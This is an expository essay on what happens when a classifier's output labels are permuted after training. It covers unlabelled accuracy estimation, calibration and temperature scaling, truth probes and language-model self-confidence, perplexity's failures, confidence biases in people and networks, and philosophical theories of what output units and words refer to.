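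### Estimating accuracy from a confidence threshold

Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence, works as follows.

1. Compute a confidence for each image in a labelled set, using either the highest probability or the negative entropy.
2. Mark the answers. Suppose 880 out of 1,000 are right.
3. Find the threshold that exactly 880 of the images exceed, for example a confidence of 0.62.
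4. On new, unlabelled images, report the share above 0.62 as the estimated accuracy. If 1,500 out of 2,000 exceed it, the estimate is 75%.

The classifier may be wrong on some of the 880 images above the threshold, but it is right on an equal number below it, so the two cancel out. The method assumes that they will also cancel out on the new images.

This often worked well. Garg and colleagues rescaled the logits by a constant chosen on labelled data, then used entropy as the confidence measure. On newly collected versions of ImageNet and similar natural variants, their estimates missed the true accuracy by 0.80 percentage points on average. Averaging the model's highest probability for each image missed by 6.02 points. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the two methods missed by 3.87 and 11.91 points, respectively.

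The method did much worse when the new images showed unfamiliar kinds of object within the old classes. Its average errors on four such datasets ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, although it still did better than competing methods. If a label switch renamed every unit, a correct accuracy estimate of 75% would stay the same, but true accuracy would fall to at most 25%.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, improve on this by fitting separate thresholds, or other corrections, for each predicted class. Networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single threshold fits neither group well. Li and colleagues also average the results of three estimation methods. Across three image-classification tasks, including skin-lesion photographs from several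 institutions, their average error in estimating accuracy was 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best earlier method. They used different combinations of methods for different tasks and metrics, which may make the improvement look larger than it is.

An average error of 3.09 points is good, but labelling at most about 170 randomly chosen images would be just as accurate, without any assumption about how the data had changed. The unlabelled method is most useful where labels are expensive, as in medicine, or where conditions change too often for repeated labelling. It is less reliable for some other metrics, such as precision (the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it), for which the average error was 24.10 points.

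Li and colleagues say that unlabelled data are not generally enough to determine a model's performance, and they ask users to make sure that the labels mean the same thing in the old and new data. A label switch is an extreme violation of that condition. They recommend checking a small labelled sample when the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed.

### Class frequencies as a check on the names

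We can detect some label switches if we know how common each class is. If a tenth of patients have a disease and a classifier suddenly reports it in nine tenths of them, its two labels may have been swapped.

Donmez, Balasubramanian and Lebanon (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II*, turn this into a method for estimating the loss of two-class linear classifiers. They assume that the user knows the share of each class, that the shares are unequal, and that the scores within each class follow a normal distribution. Together, the scores then form a mixture of two bell curves. From unlabelled data, the user can identify both curves and the share of the data in each, but needs the known class shares to tell which class each curve represents. For example, if one curve holds 70% of the data and class 1 is known to make up 70%, that curve must belong to class 1.

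Researchers tested whether they could estimate a classifier's loss from unlabelled data, using six pairs of newsgroup topics. They trained on some subtopics and estimated the loss on others. The estimates were within 4.4% of the true log loss, which penalises a classifier for giving the correct class a low probability. The larger class made up between 71% and 83% of each test set. In another experiment, they trained a classifier using only unlabelled news stories and the share of stories in each class. Its error rate was about 10%, compared with 30% for always choosing the larger class.

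The method cannot work when the classes are equally common, because both ways of assigning the names fit equally well. When the shares are nearly equal, it works in principle but needs much more data. If a classifier perfectly separates two classes with shares of 70% and 30%, 15 random images are enough to detect a switch in the names with a 5% chance of error. With shares of 51% and 49%, it takes about 6,800 images.

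With more classes, frequencies cannot reveal a switch between any two that are equally common. All ten classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so no switch would show up. The check also assumes that the classes' true frequencies stay the same. A jump from 10% to 90% positive results could come from a switch or an outbreak, and unlabelled results alone might not distinguish them.

Several recent methods similarly depend on known frequencies. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the class frequencies in the training data as a reference, and most of its error-rate estimates were within 0.1 of the true value. Frequencies can also limit how accurate a model could be. In one of Corrada-Emmanuel's examples, GPT-4 compares 25 pairs of answers and calls only 3 of them ties. If the answer key contains 8 ties, GPT-4 can have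 identified at most 3 of them.

### True and false in unsupervised probes

In contrast-consistent search, the ambiguity between true and false comes from the training loss. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". A probe reads the model's internal state for each statement and gives a probability $p$ that the statement is true. Training minimises

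$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2,$$

averaged over all the questions. The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one. The second rules out the empty solution in which both are 0.5, by pushing one of them towards zero.

Exchanging $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ changes neither term, since the first depends only on their sum and the second only on the smaller one. The probe's final probability for "Yes" is

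$$\tilde p = \tfrac12\big(p(x^+) + 1 - p(x^-)\big),$$

and the exchange turns it into $1 - \tilde p$. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, have a loss of 0.01 and give 0.9 for "Yes". Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same loss and give 0.1.

Reversing the probe itself, by replacing every $p$ with $1 - p$, has this effect exactly when the two probabilities add up to one. Otherwise the second term can change slightly. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while the reversed probabilities, 0.1 and 0.8, give 0.02. The difference comes from imperfect consistency and does not indicate which end means "true".

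Burns and colleagues therefore reported the higher of the two possible accuracies, which averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers. Picking the higher score explains little of the 71.2%, because random guessing on 400 test questions, the usual number, would average about 52% under the same rule.

Later methods have the same ambiguity. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) recasts the search as an eigenvector problem, and reversing an eigenvector always gives another equally good one. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, proves the point for a method that uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Let $h_i^A$ and $h_i^B$ be the model's internal states for the two sentences in pair $i$, and let $s_i$ be 1 or −1 depending on which one the researcher calls true. The method finds the main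 direction of the differences $d_i = s_i(h_i^A - h_i^B)$, and this depends only on

$$\sum_i d_i d_i^{\top} = \sum_i s_i^2\,(h_i^A - h_i^B)(h_i^A - h_i^B)^{\top}.$$

Scrambling the labels within every pair leaves the line unchanged, because $s_i^2 = 1$. We need labels only to decide which end of the line means "true", which takes a single bit. In a small language model, the direction separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts. People still had to know the facts to write the pairs.

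A sign chosen for one kind of sentence can be wrong for another. Vicidomini fitted a truth direction to affirmative sentences, and its AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones. The direction still separated true negated sentences from false ones, but it usually ranked the false ones higher. One bit is therefore enough to set the sign only if the same sign is correct for every kind of sentence.

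### How little it takes to undo a switch

If all $k!$ label maps are equally likely, finding the right one requires $\log_2(k!)$ bits of information. That is 1 bit for two classes, 2.6 for three, 21.8 for ten and about 8,530 for a thousand.

A nearly perfect classifier with ten classes needs only nine labelled examples. The user picks an image for which unit 1 wins and asks someone what it shows, then does the same for units 2 to 9. The first label selects one of ten names, the next selects one of the nine left, and so on, and the last unit gets the remaining name. The information adds up exactly:

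$$\log_2 10 + \log_2 9 + \dots + \log_2 2 = \log_2(10!) \approx 21.8.$$

Because a network makes errors, one labelled image per unit may not be enough to identify the class each unit represents. Gogulapati's network was 92.92% accurate on CIFAR-10. If its error rate were similar for every unit, labelling one random image for each of the ten units would identify all ten classes correctly only about 48% of the time. Taking a majority vote over five images per unit, or 50 labels in all, would raise this to about 97%.

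Using the confidence scores to choose images reduces the labelling needed to recover the map between output units and class names. Only 8 of the 5,000 images with the lowest entropy were misclassified, so labelling ten images from that group, one for each unit, would recover the whole map about 98% of the time if errors were spread evenly. Confidence therefore still helps identify which images are worth labelling after a switch, although it can't reveal the right names.

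A label switch takes little information to undo because it changes the labels of all images in a class in the same way. If the label of each of 10,000 images in ten classes could have changed separately, recovering the answer key would take up to 33,219 bits, or a label for every image.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a set of plausible classes for each input, using a separate score threshold for each class. They construct two situations with the same labelled training data and the same new inputs, but a group of inputs belongs to a certain class in only one of the situations. The two cannot be told apart, even with unlimited unlabelled data, so a rule that is safe in both must return needlessly large sets in one of them. Setting the thresholds for $K$ classes to within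 $\varepsilon$ requires a number of new labels proportional to $K \log K / \varepsilon^2$, so halving the allowed error takes about four times as many labels.

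## Confidence that has been tied to correct answers

The main reply to the thought experiment is that people can use labelled examples to adjust a network's confidence scores until they match how often its answers are right. The adjusted scores then carry information about accuracy. But the adjustment depends on the label map in use at the time, so if the labels are switched later, the network still outputs the same scores as before.

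### Fitting a temperature

The most popular adjustment, temperature scaling, multiplies all the logits by one positive number, $\beta$, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that this simple method was often the most effective way to correct poorly calibrated networks.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe the usual way to choose $\beta$. Engineers run the network on $n$ fresh labelled inputs, the calibration set, and pick the value that minimises the cross-entropy

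$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_\beta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_\beta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the rescaled probability of the correct class $y_i$ for input $x_i$.

A two-class network might give every answer a confidence of 0.95 but be right only 80% of the time. Its two logits then differ by $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. If $c$ is the confidence after rescaling, the loss is $-0.8\ln c - 0.2\ln(1-c)$, which is lowest at $c = 0.8$. That requires a logit difference of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so $\beta$ is about 0.47. After rescaling, the network is calibrated because its confidence in every answer is 0.80, the same as its accuracy.

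If someone then swaps the two names, the network's confidence is still 0.80, but its accuracy is 20%. Fitting $\beta$ again on newly labelled examples would only partly help. The loss would now be lowest at $c = 0.2$, but no positive $\beta$ can lower the winning class's confidence below 0.5. The fit would therefore push $\beta$ towards zero and every confidence towards 0.5, which removes the false confidence without correcting the wrong answers.

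Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling that never changes the predicted class. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, multiplies the list of logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each. Given new labels, it could learn to swap the two logits and so undo the switch. But it has more parameters, 110 for ten classes, so it is harder to fit on a small calibration set.

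Temperature scaling can also fail when the calibration set is small. If the network makes no errors on that set, the loss keeps falling as $\beta$ grows, so the fit pushes every confidence towards 1. A network that is 95% accurate has a 36% chance of making no errors on 20 images. Engineers can guard against this by capping $\beta$ at 1.

The fit also depends on whose answers are in the answer key. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) examines models fitted to a single label per item on data where people disagree. In all nine configurations tested, the models' probabilities failed to match the spread of human labels, and the gap was roughly thirty times larger for language than for images.

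### Training a separate confidence output

Researchers can also train a network to predict whether its own answer is right. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) built image networks with two output layers on top of shared inner layers. One layer chose the class, and the other produced a confidence between 0 and 1. The training target for confidence was 1 when the chosen class was correct and 0 when it was wrong. If the network cannot tell certain images apart and gets seven in ten of them right, the best prediction for each of those images is 0.7.

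This confidence output is trained on whether the network's answers are correct. After training, the network computes it from its internal state without the answer key, so it is a score-only measure. How it relates to accuracy depends on when the labels are switched. One example is a two-class network that is right 90% of the time on every kind of image, with a confidence output trained separately while the classifier stays fixed.

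| Order of events | Reported confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Train the confidence output, no switch | 0.9 | 90% |
| Train the confidence output, then switch the names | 0.9 | 10% |
| Switch the names, then train the confidence output | 0.1 | 10% |

In the last row, the confidence output is calibrated even though nearly all the answers are wrong. A user could reach 90% accuracy by always taking the other answer. The first and last rows have identical classification scores but different confidences, so an internal measure can carry information about the label map, but only about the map under which it was trained. This limits the thought experiment, which concerns switches made after training.

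### Language models trained to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested what such training teaches language models. Metacognition here means estimating how likely one's own answers are to be right. They used ten open-weight models and three collections of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro on science and other academic subjects, MedMCQA on medicine, and a custom set of arithmetic problems called MATH. Two of the collections had both four-option and ten-option versions, making five datasets in total.

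Researchers recorded the probability the original model gave to the correct option on each question and called this its accuracy. They then trained a small set of extra weights and a probe to predict this probability before the model answered. The test questions came from different topics than the training questions.

Before training, the models' verbal estimates of their own accuracy had almost no relation to their true accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73. Part of the gain may come from the switch to a probe rather than from training, since the comparison changed both.

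The trained confidence followed accuracy closely only on some datasets. On others it followed the consistency of the model's output, which Yax and colleagues define as

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities over the $M$ options. This is the entropy measure from ordinary classifiers, turned round so that 1 means complete certainty. A model that puts 0.97 on one of four options and 0.01 on each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is correct and 0.01 if it is not, but consistency is the same in both cases.

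The table gives correlations for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, with four-option questions.

| Dataset | Confidence and accuracy | Confidence and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| MATH | 0.99 | 0.84 |

Across the ten models, confidence was generally closer to consistency on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, and closer to accuracy on the MATH sets. For example, when Qwen3.5-9B reliably chose the same wrong option on medical questions, its confidence was often high and never fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

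Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resemble the training questions. The arithmetic topics were similar to one another, while a medical model might be trained on other specialties and then tested on ophthalmology. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on new arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across individual questions too, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

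The training seems to teach the model something like how often it has been right on familiar topics. On unfamiliar topics, its confidence depends on how concentrated its probabilities are, which a label switch does not change. Yax and colleagues conclude that highly consistent errors may not be detectable from inside the model, because a firmly held falsehood can produce the same signal as a firmly held truth. They tested small models that answered without written reasoning, so their evidence does not settle what larger models can learn.

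### Confidence in words and shuffled targets

A model might learn to state sensible-looking confidence figures without learning anything about which answers are right. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, used a control that distinguishes these two kinds of learning. The paper studied Gemma 3 4B, a small language model that gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its trivia answers. Its stated confidence was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554.

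Cacioli asked the model each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and turned the number of correct answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most frequent answer to each question and the target for that question. A second copy was trained on the same answers, but with the targets shuffled randomly among the questions.

On 1,000 new trivia questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774 after training on real targets but was 0.501 after training on shuffled ones, so practice at writing percentages cannot explain the improvement. A probe on the original model's internal states had already reached 0.837 in its best position. Training therefore probably made existing information available in words more than it created new information.

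Shuffling targets breaks every connection between a question and its target before training, so there is nothing useful to learn. A label switch comes after training and reverses or rearranges a connection the model has already learned. If Cacioli had exchanged the high and low targets instead of shuffling them, the model would probably have learned a reversed signal.

The positive result needs replication because it was not part of Cacioli's original plan. The preregistered version used only questions whose most frequent answer was correct, so almost all the targets were high, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. In the successful version, the model gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%, but those answers were right 22.3% and 77.1% of the time, respectively. Accuracy on the trivia questions also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%.

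A model's confidence can predict whether its answers are correct without reflecting much knowledge of that particular model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 language models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then compared the replies with the models' results. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered "no". For example, if questions were rated from 1 to 10 by difficulty, one model might say yes up to level 8 and another up to level 5. They would disagree only on levels 6 to 8, where the first model would always say yes.

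Moran and Whiting tested whether such disagreements predicted performance. When one model said it could answer a question and another said it couldn't, the first was only slightly more likely to do better, and this advantage disappeared once Moran and Whiting accounted for some models being better overall. Mathematics appeared to be an exception because the models trained to reason were solving the problems when asked about their confidence.

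A shared sense of difficulty is still useful for deciding which questions to check, but it is a poor basis for choosing which of two models to trust on a given question. These were single yes-or-no judgements from models without special confidence training, so they don't rule out that training of the kind Yax and colleagues used could add knowledge specific to one model.

### Scores that mix confidence with correctness

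Some common measures combine confidence and correctness in a single number. Perplexity, which researchers use to judge language models, depends on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so a label switch can change it. But it also changes when only confidence changes, which can make it a misleading guide to accuracy.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a simple case with two classes and the same confidence, $c$, for every answer. The correct class receives probability $c$ when the model is right and $1-c$ when it is wrong. With accuracy $a$, the logarithm of the perplexity is

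$$\ln \text{perplexity} = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c).$$

Lower is better. Here are three models under this formula.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.60 | 0.632 |
| B | 80% | 0.95 | 0.640 |
| C | 68% | 0.70 | 0.628 |

Perplexity ranks C first and B last, although B is the most accurate and C the least. It penalizes B's errors heavily because each one gives the correct class a probability of only 0.05. At a confidence of 0.95, a model needs an accuracy of at least 80.3% to match A. C beats A because A is underconfident, and C's higher confidence improves its perplexity more than its slightly lower accuracy worsens it.

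Veličković and colleagues also looked for such misrankings in practice. They trained a small language model to decide whether strings of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of similar length, perplexity predicted accuracy well, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

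Averaging over a long output can also hide an error. If a model must copy 1,000 bits and gives 999 of them a probability of 0.999 but the last one only 0.001, the copy is wrong, but the average log-perplexity is about 0.008, which is close to perfect. Veličković and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of language models, if a model confidently copies one endless string, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly with almost no increase in perplexity.

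### When a rational belief differs from measured performance

Confidence can also differ from accuracy for a perfectly rational decision-maker who knows exactly how a task works. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014) show in *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making* that whether the two differ depends on how an experimenter measures performance.

They describe a game with two three-sided coins. An experimenter secretly picks one of the coins, with equal probability, and tosses it. The player knows the odds for both coins but sees only which side came up, and must say which coin was tossed. In one version, coin 1 lands on side 1 with probability 1/3, on side 2 with probability 2/3, and never on side 3. Coin 2 is fair. In 600 typical rounds, the results would be:

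| Side | Rounds with coin 1 | Rounds with coin 2 | Player's choice | Player's belief in being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | coin 1 (a tie) | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | coin 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | coin 2 | 100% |

The beliefs are calibrated in every row, but perception experiments usually measure performance for a fixed stimulus, which here means one coin at a time. In the 300 rounds with coin 1, the player is always right, but the player's average belief when choosing coin 1 is only 60%. In the 300 rounds with coin 2, the player is right 33% of the time, but is certain whenever choosing coin 2.

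Let $z$ be the true coin and $d$ the player's choice. The performance measured by the experimenter is $p(d=k \mid z=k)$, and the player's average belief on choosing $k$ is $p(z=k \mid d=k)$. The two are related by

$$p(d=k \mid z=k)\,p(z=k) = p(z=k \mid d=k)\,p(d=k).$$

They are equal only if the player chooses $k$ as often as $k$ is correct. The player in the example chooses coin 1 in five sixths of the rounds, although it is correct in only half. Choosing it less often would not improve the player's accuracy, because the player already makes the best guess for each side.

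The mismatch arises because the experimenter sorts the rounds by a fact that the player doesn't know. Sorting the rounds by the player's choice removes the mismatch. The player chooses coin 1 in 500 rounds and is right in 300 of them, or 60%, which matches the player's belief. Over all 600 rounds, average belief and accuracy are both 67%.

An experimenter who sorts trials by choice may still learn only the average belief. Drugowitsch and colleagues compared two standard models of how people judge whether moving dots are going left or right. In one, the diffusion model, evidence for one direction raises a running total and evidence for the other lowers it, until the total reaches one of two boundaries. If the directions are equally likely and the boundaries are symmetrical, the choice and the time taken completely determine the belief, so the experimenter can work it out from the accuracy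 at each decision time.

A race model keeps a separate total for each direction, and the first total to reach a boundary wins. A narrow win should leave the decision-maker less sure than a clear one, but the experimenter cannot observe the losing total. In simulations of this model, the correlation between measured accuracy and belief on individual trials was only about 0.18.

The same reasoning may explain the hard–easy effect, people's tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If someone answers equal numbers of hard and easy questions, gets 60% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones right, and can't tell which are which, their rational confidence is 75% on every question. An experimenter who sorts the questions by difficulty will then find overconfidence on the hard ones and underconfidence on the easy ones.

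So a gap between confidence and accuracy on one kind of input does not by itself show that a system's confidence is faulty. The label switch is different because it breaks the assumption that the decision-maker has a correct model of the task. It can also create a large gap across all inputs combined, which would not happen to the player in the coin game.

### The positive evidence bias

A well-known gap of this kind is the positive evidence bias, which is people's tendency to give more weight to evidence for their choice than to evidence against it when judging how sure they are. If an experimenter makes an image clearer but adds enough noise to keep accuracy the same, people usually become more confident.

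Webb and colleagues found the same bias in their networks with separate confidence outputs, even though training had rewarded those outputs only for predicting whether the network's answer was correct. They then varied the training images of handwritten digits and tested the networks on two sets of images, one with high contrast and high noise and the other with low contrast and low noise. The sets were matched so that the networks were equally accurate on both.

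| What varied in the training images | Confidence on high-contrast, noisy images compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Contrast and noise | Higher by 0.05 |
| Contrast only | Higher by 0.27 |
| Noise only | Lower |
| Both, in a fixed ratio | No significant difference |

These results support the view that the bias is rational given the training data. When only contrast varied in training, high contrast strongly predicted a correct answer, so a good predictor would rely on it. Low noise was the better predictor when only noise varied. The test images broke these patterns because accuracy was matched across the two sets. The confidence output still gave estimates that were sensible for its training images, much as a confidence output keeps giving its old estimates after a label switch.

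The bias does not require training on correctness. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* (Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) tested three ordinary image networks, taking confidence from the same output as the decision. The researchers raised the contrast of striped patterns along with features that made the task harder, such as noise, keeping accuracy at about 70%. All three networks became more confident.

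Their explanation is that the outputs for the two answers moved further apart and also became more spread out. These two changes had opposite effects on accuracy and cancelled out, but more outputs took extreme values. In the simplest case, every output doubles, which raises confidence without changing the answers. Temperature scaling did not remove the effect, which is expected because a single $\beta$ rescales the outputs for both kinds of image by the same factor.

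The networks did not always behave like people. When they judged whether a group of colored patches was redder or bluer on average, making the colors both stronger and more varied raised their confidence, whereas earlier experiments had found that this lowers people's confidence.

Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, offer another rational explanation, in which people consider more possibilities than the experimenter allows. Let $x_i$ be the evidence for possibility $i$. With $k$ equally likely possibilities and a simple model of noise, the correct probability for the chosen one, $a$, is

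$$c = \frac{e^{\mu x_a}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{\mu x_j}},$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the signal. This is a softmax. Suppose that $\mu = 1$, and that the evidence is 2 for the chosen answer, 1 for the alternative and 0 for everything else. Raising the first two figures by 1 leaves the difference between them unchanged.

| Possibilities considered | Confidence with evidence of 2 and 1 | Confidence with evidence of 3 and 2 |
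|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

When there are only two possible answers, the extra evidence for the choice and the extra evidence against it cancel out. When there are ten, the extra evidence also favors both allowed answers over the other eight, so confidence rises even though the choice between the two stays the same. Kozyra and colleagues tested this idea by retraining Webb and colleagues' networks on two to ten different digits, and the bias grew with the number of digits.

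This is rational only if the person has reason to consider the other eight possibilities. Someone who knows that one of two answers must be right should never have less than 50% confidence in the more likely one, so 0.41 would be a mistake. Dividing by the total for the two allowed answers would give 0.73 in both cases and remove the bias. In Kozyra and colleagues' simulations, the extra possibilities also made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

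Mazor, Charles and colleagues (2023), in *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination*, compared four rational models with the results of four experiments. Two of the models reproduced the positive evidence bias that people showed when choosing between two stimuli. But when people had to say whether a bright stimulus was present, they were more confident that it was present if one of the stimuli was unusually dark, and none of the models could explain this.

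## What an output unit stands for after the switch

Suppose someone peels the printed scale off a glass thermometer and sticks it back upside down. When the temperature is 20 degrees, the liquid reaches its usual height, but the number beside it is now 80. People who count the scale as part of the thermometer will say that it gives false readings, while people who mean only the tube will say that it works and is being misread. They agree about every physical fact and differ only about what the word "thermometer" covers.

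A label switch leaves the same choice of whether to count the label map as part of the model. If we do, the model now outputs "dog" when it should output "cat". If the map is instead part of how people read the model, only its readers have made a mistake. The better description depends partly on the purpose. A company that sells a network with its list of names is selling a product that gives wrong answers. Someone studying what the network learned can ignore the list, because it was edited after training. Azizi and colleagues' LAYA models are a harder case because they take the labels as input.

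Even after we choose a boundary, we still have to ask whether a network without its list of names can be right or wrong about anything. The height of the liquid in an unmarked thermometer depends on the temperature, but it isn't a right or wrong reading. Similarly, unit 1's score may depend on whether a cat is present without meaning "cat" until someone attaches a name. The answer depends on what gives a state its meaning, which philosophers have tried to explain by causes, functions and relations to other states.

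### Causes, functions and roles

On a simple causal account, a state means whatever causes it. Cats still make unit 1 win after the switch, so unit 1 still means "cat".

It is difficult to define what an output unit stands for in a way that allows the unit to be wrong. In the earlier example of 100 photographs, unit 1 won for 30 cats, 4 dogs and a fox. If the unit stands for whatever makes it win, then it stands for "a cat, or one of those dogs, or that fox", and it was right all 35 times. Counting only the most common cause would give "cat" here, but the same rule would give "burnt toast" for a smoke alarm that goes off more often for toast than for fires, even though the alarm still signals fire.

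A functional account handles the smoke alarm case by defining what a state means as what it is supposed to respond to. For a network, training determines this. Unit 1 was trained to win for cats, so its wins for the 4 dogs and the fox were errors. An edit made after training cannot change what the unit was trained to do, so on this account too, unit 1 still means "cat".

But training rarely determines a single job for a unit. Training raised unit 1's score for photographs that annotators had called cats, so the unit's job could be to detect cats, to detect whatever annotators call cats, or to make the whole program print "cat" at the right times. After a switch, the unit still does the first two jobs but fails at the third. The training record fits all three descriptions, so the functional account brings back the original question of where the model ends. The account also implies that if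 chance produced a network with the same weights, its outputs would mean nothing, even though it would sort photographs equally well.

On a third account, a state's meaning depends on its role among other states. A person connects "cat" with "animal", "purrs" and "smaller than most dogs". Unit 1 has far fewer connections. Features such as pointed ears may raise its score, and its probability falls when another unit's score rises. Renaming the unit changes none of these connections, so its role stays the same, but such a limited role hardly seems enough to make it mean "cat".

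Even a rich inferential role may not determine what a word refers to. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) makes this point with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences from the word "water", even though they were talking about different liquids.

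None of these accounts gives much support to the idea that unit 1 comes to mean "dog" when someone edits the list. The printed word "dog" has long been used in English for dogs, and it keeps that meaning whichever unit it is attached to. So the unit can still mean "cat" while the answer on the screen, "dog", is false.

### Words learned from text alone

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. A model trained only on text has never seen a cat, so it is unclear how its word "cat" could be about cats.

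Mandelkern and Linzen answer with the example of Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, though Gödel actually did. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though the only thing he believes about "Peano" is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would not be saying anything. Luke refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

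A language model's training text has the same kind of history, so the model does not need any experience of Peano to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to the community in the way Luke does. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) pursues this question, citing the philosopher Saul Kripke's view that borrowing a word's reference takes a deferential intention, an intention to use the word for whatever others use it for. Luke has such an intention, but it is hard to say whether a language model does. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that we should not ask more of models than of small children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community.

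Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe how words could have meaning without any such intention. A photocopier's output is meaningful because of its causal link to the original, and they argue that a model's output can get its meaning from the training text in a similar way. On their view, even if a program copied single words at random from a text, each word would be meaningful, though a sentence that happened to result would not be.

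In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) instead deny that meaning has to start from reference. People understand "postage stamp" without having considered every possible stamp, such as one made of clear glass or one bigger than a house. They know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery, and a model can learn many of those relations from text. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, so they can accept the Twin Earth example and still hold that "water" meant a good deal to people who knew no chemistry.

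*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam also devised an argument that looks very much like a label switch. Suppose that Tom is a cat and Rex is a dog. Now reinterpret the language so that "Tom" refers to Rex and "cat" applies to dogs. The sentence "Tom is a cat" is then about Rex and means that Rex is a dog, so it is still true. In general, let $\pi$ be a permutation of all the objects in the world. If each name that referred to $a$ now refers to $\pi(a)$, and each predicate that applied to the set $F$ now applies to $\pi(F)$, the set of objects that $\pi$ sends the members of $F$ to, then

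$$\pi(a) \in \pi(F) \iff a \in F,$$

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value.

Putnam went further by keeping the truth values the same in every possible world, not only the actual one. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) describes his example, which replaces cats and mats with "cats\*" and "mats\*".

| Possible world | Cats\* are | Mats\* are | "A cat is on a mat" | "A cat\* is on a mat\*" |
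|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true | true |
| A cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true | true |
| No cat is on a mat | quarks | quarks | false | false |

The two sentences are true in the same circumstances. So even someone who knew exactly when people's sentences are true could not tell from that whether "cat" refers to cats or to cats\*, which in the actual world are cherries.

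Putnam changes what words refer to, coordinating the changes so that every sentence keeps its truth value. A label switch changes which words the program prints without a matching change in their public meanings, so true answers become false. The example of 100 photographs shows the difference.

| Change | Printed for most cats | Meaning of "cat" and "dog" | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "cat" | usual | 88 |
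| Exchange the two names | "dog" | usual | 37 |
| Exchange the names and their meanings | "dog" | exchanged | 88 |

Accuracy returns to its original value in the last row because the new meanings undo the exchange of names. So the claim that accuracy falls to 37% depends on the words keeping their usual meanings. If nothing determined what "cat" refers to, there would be no reason to prefer the second row to the third.

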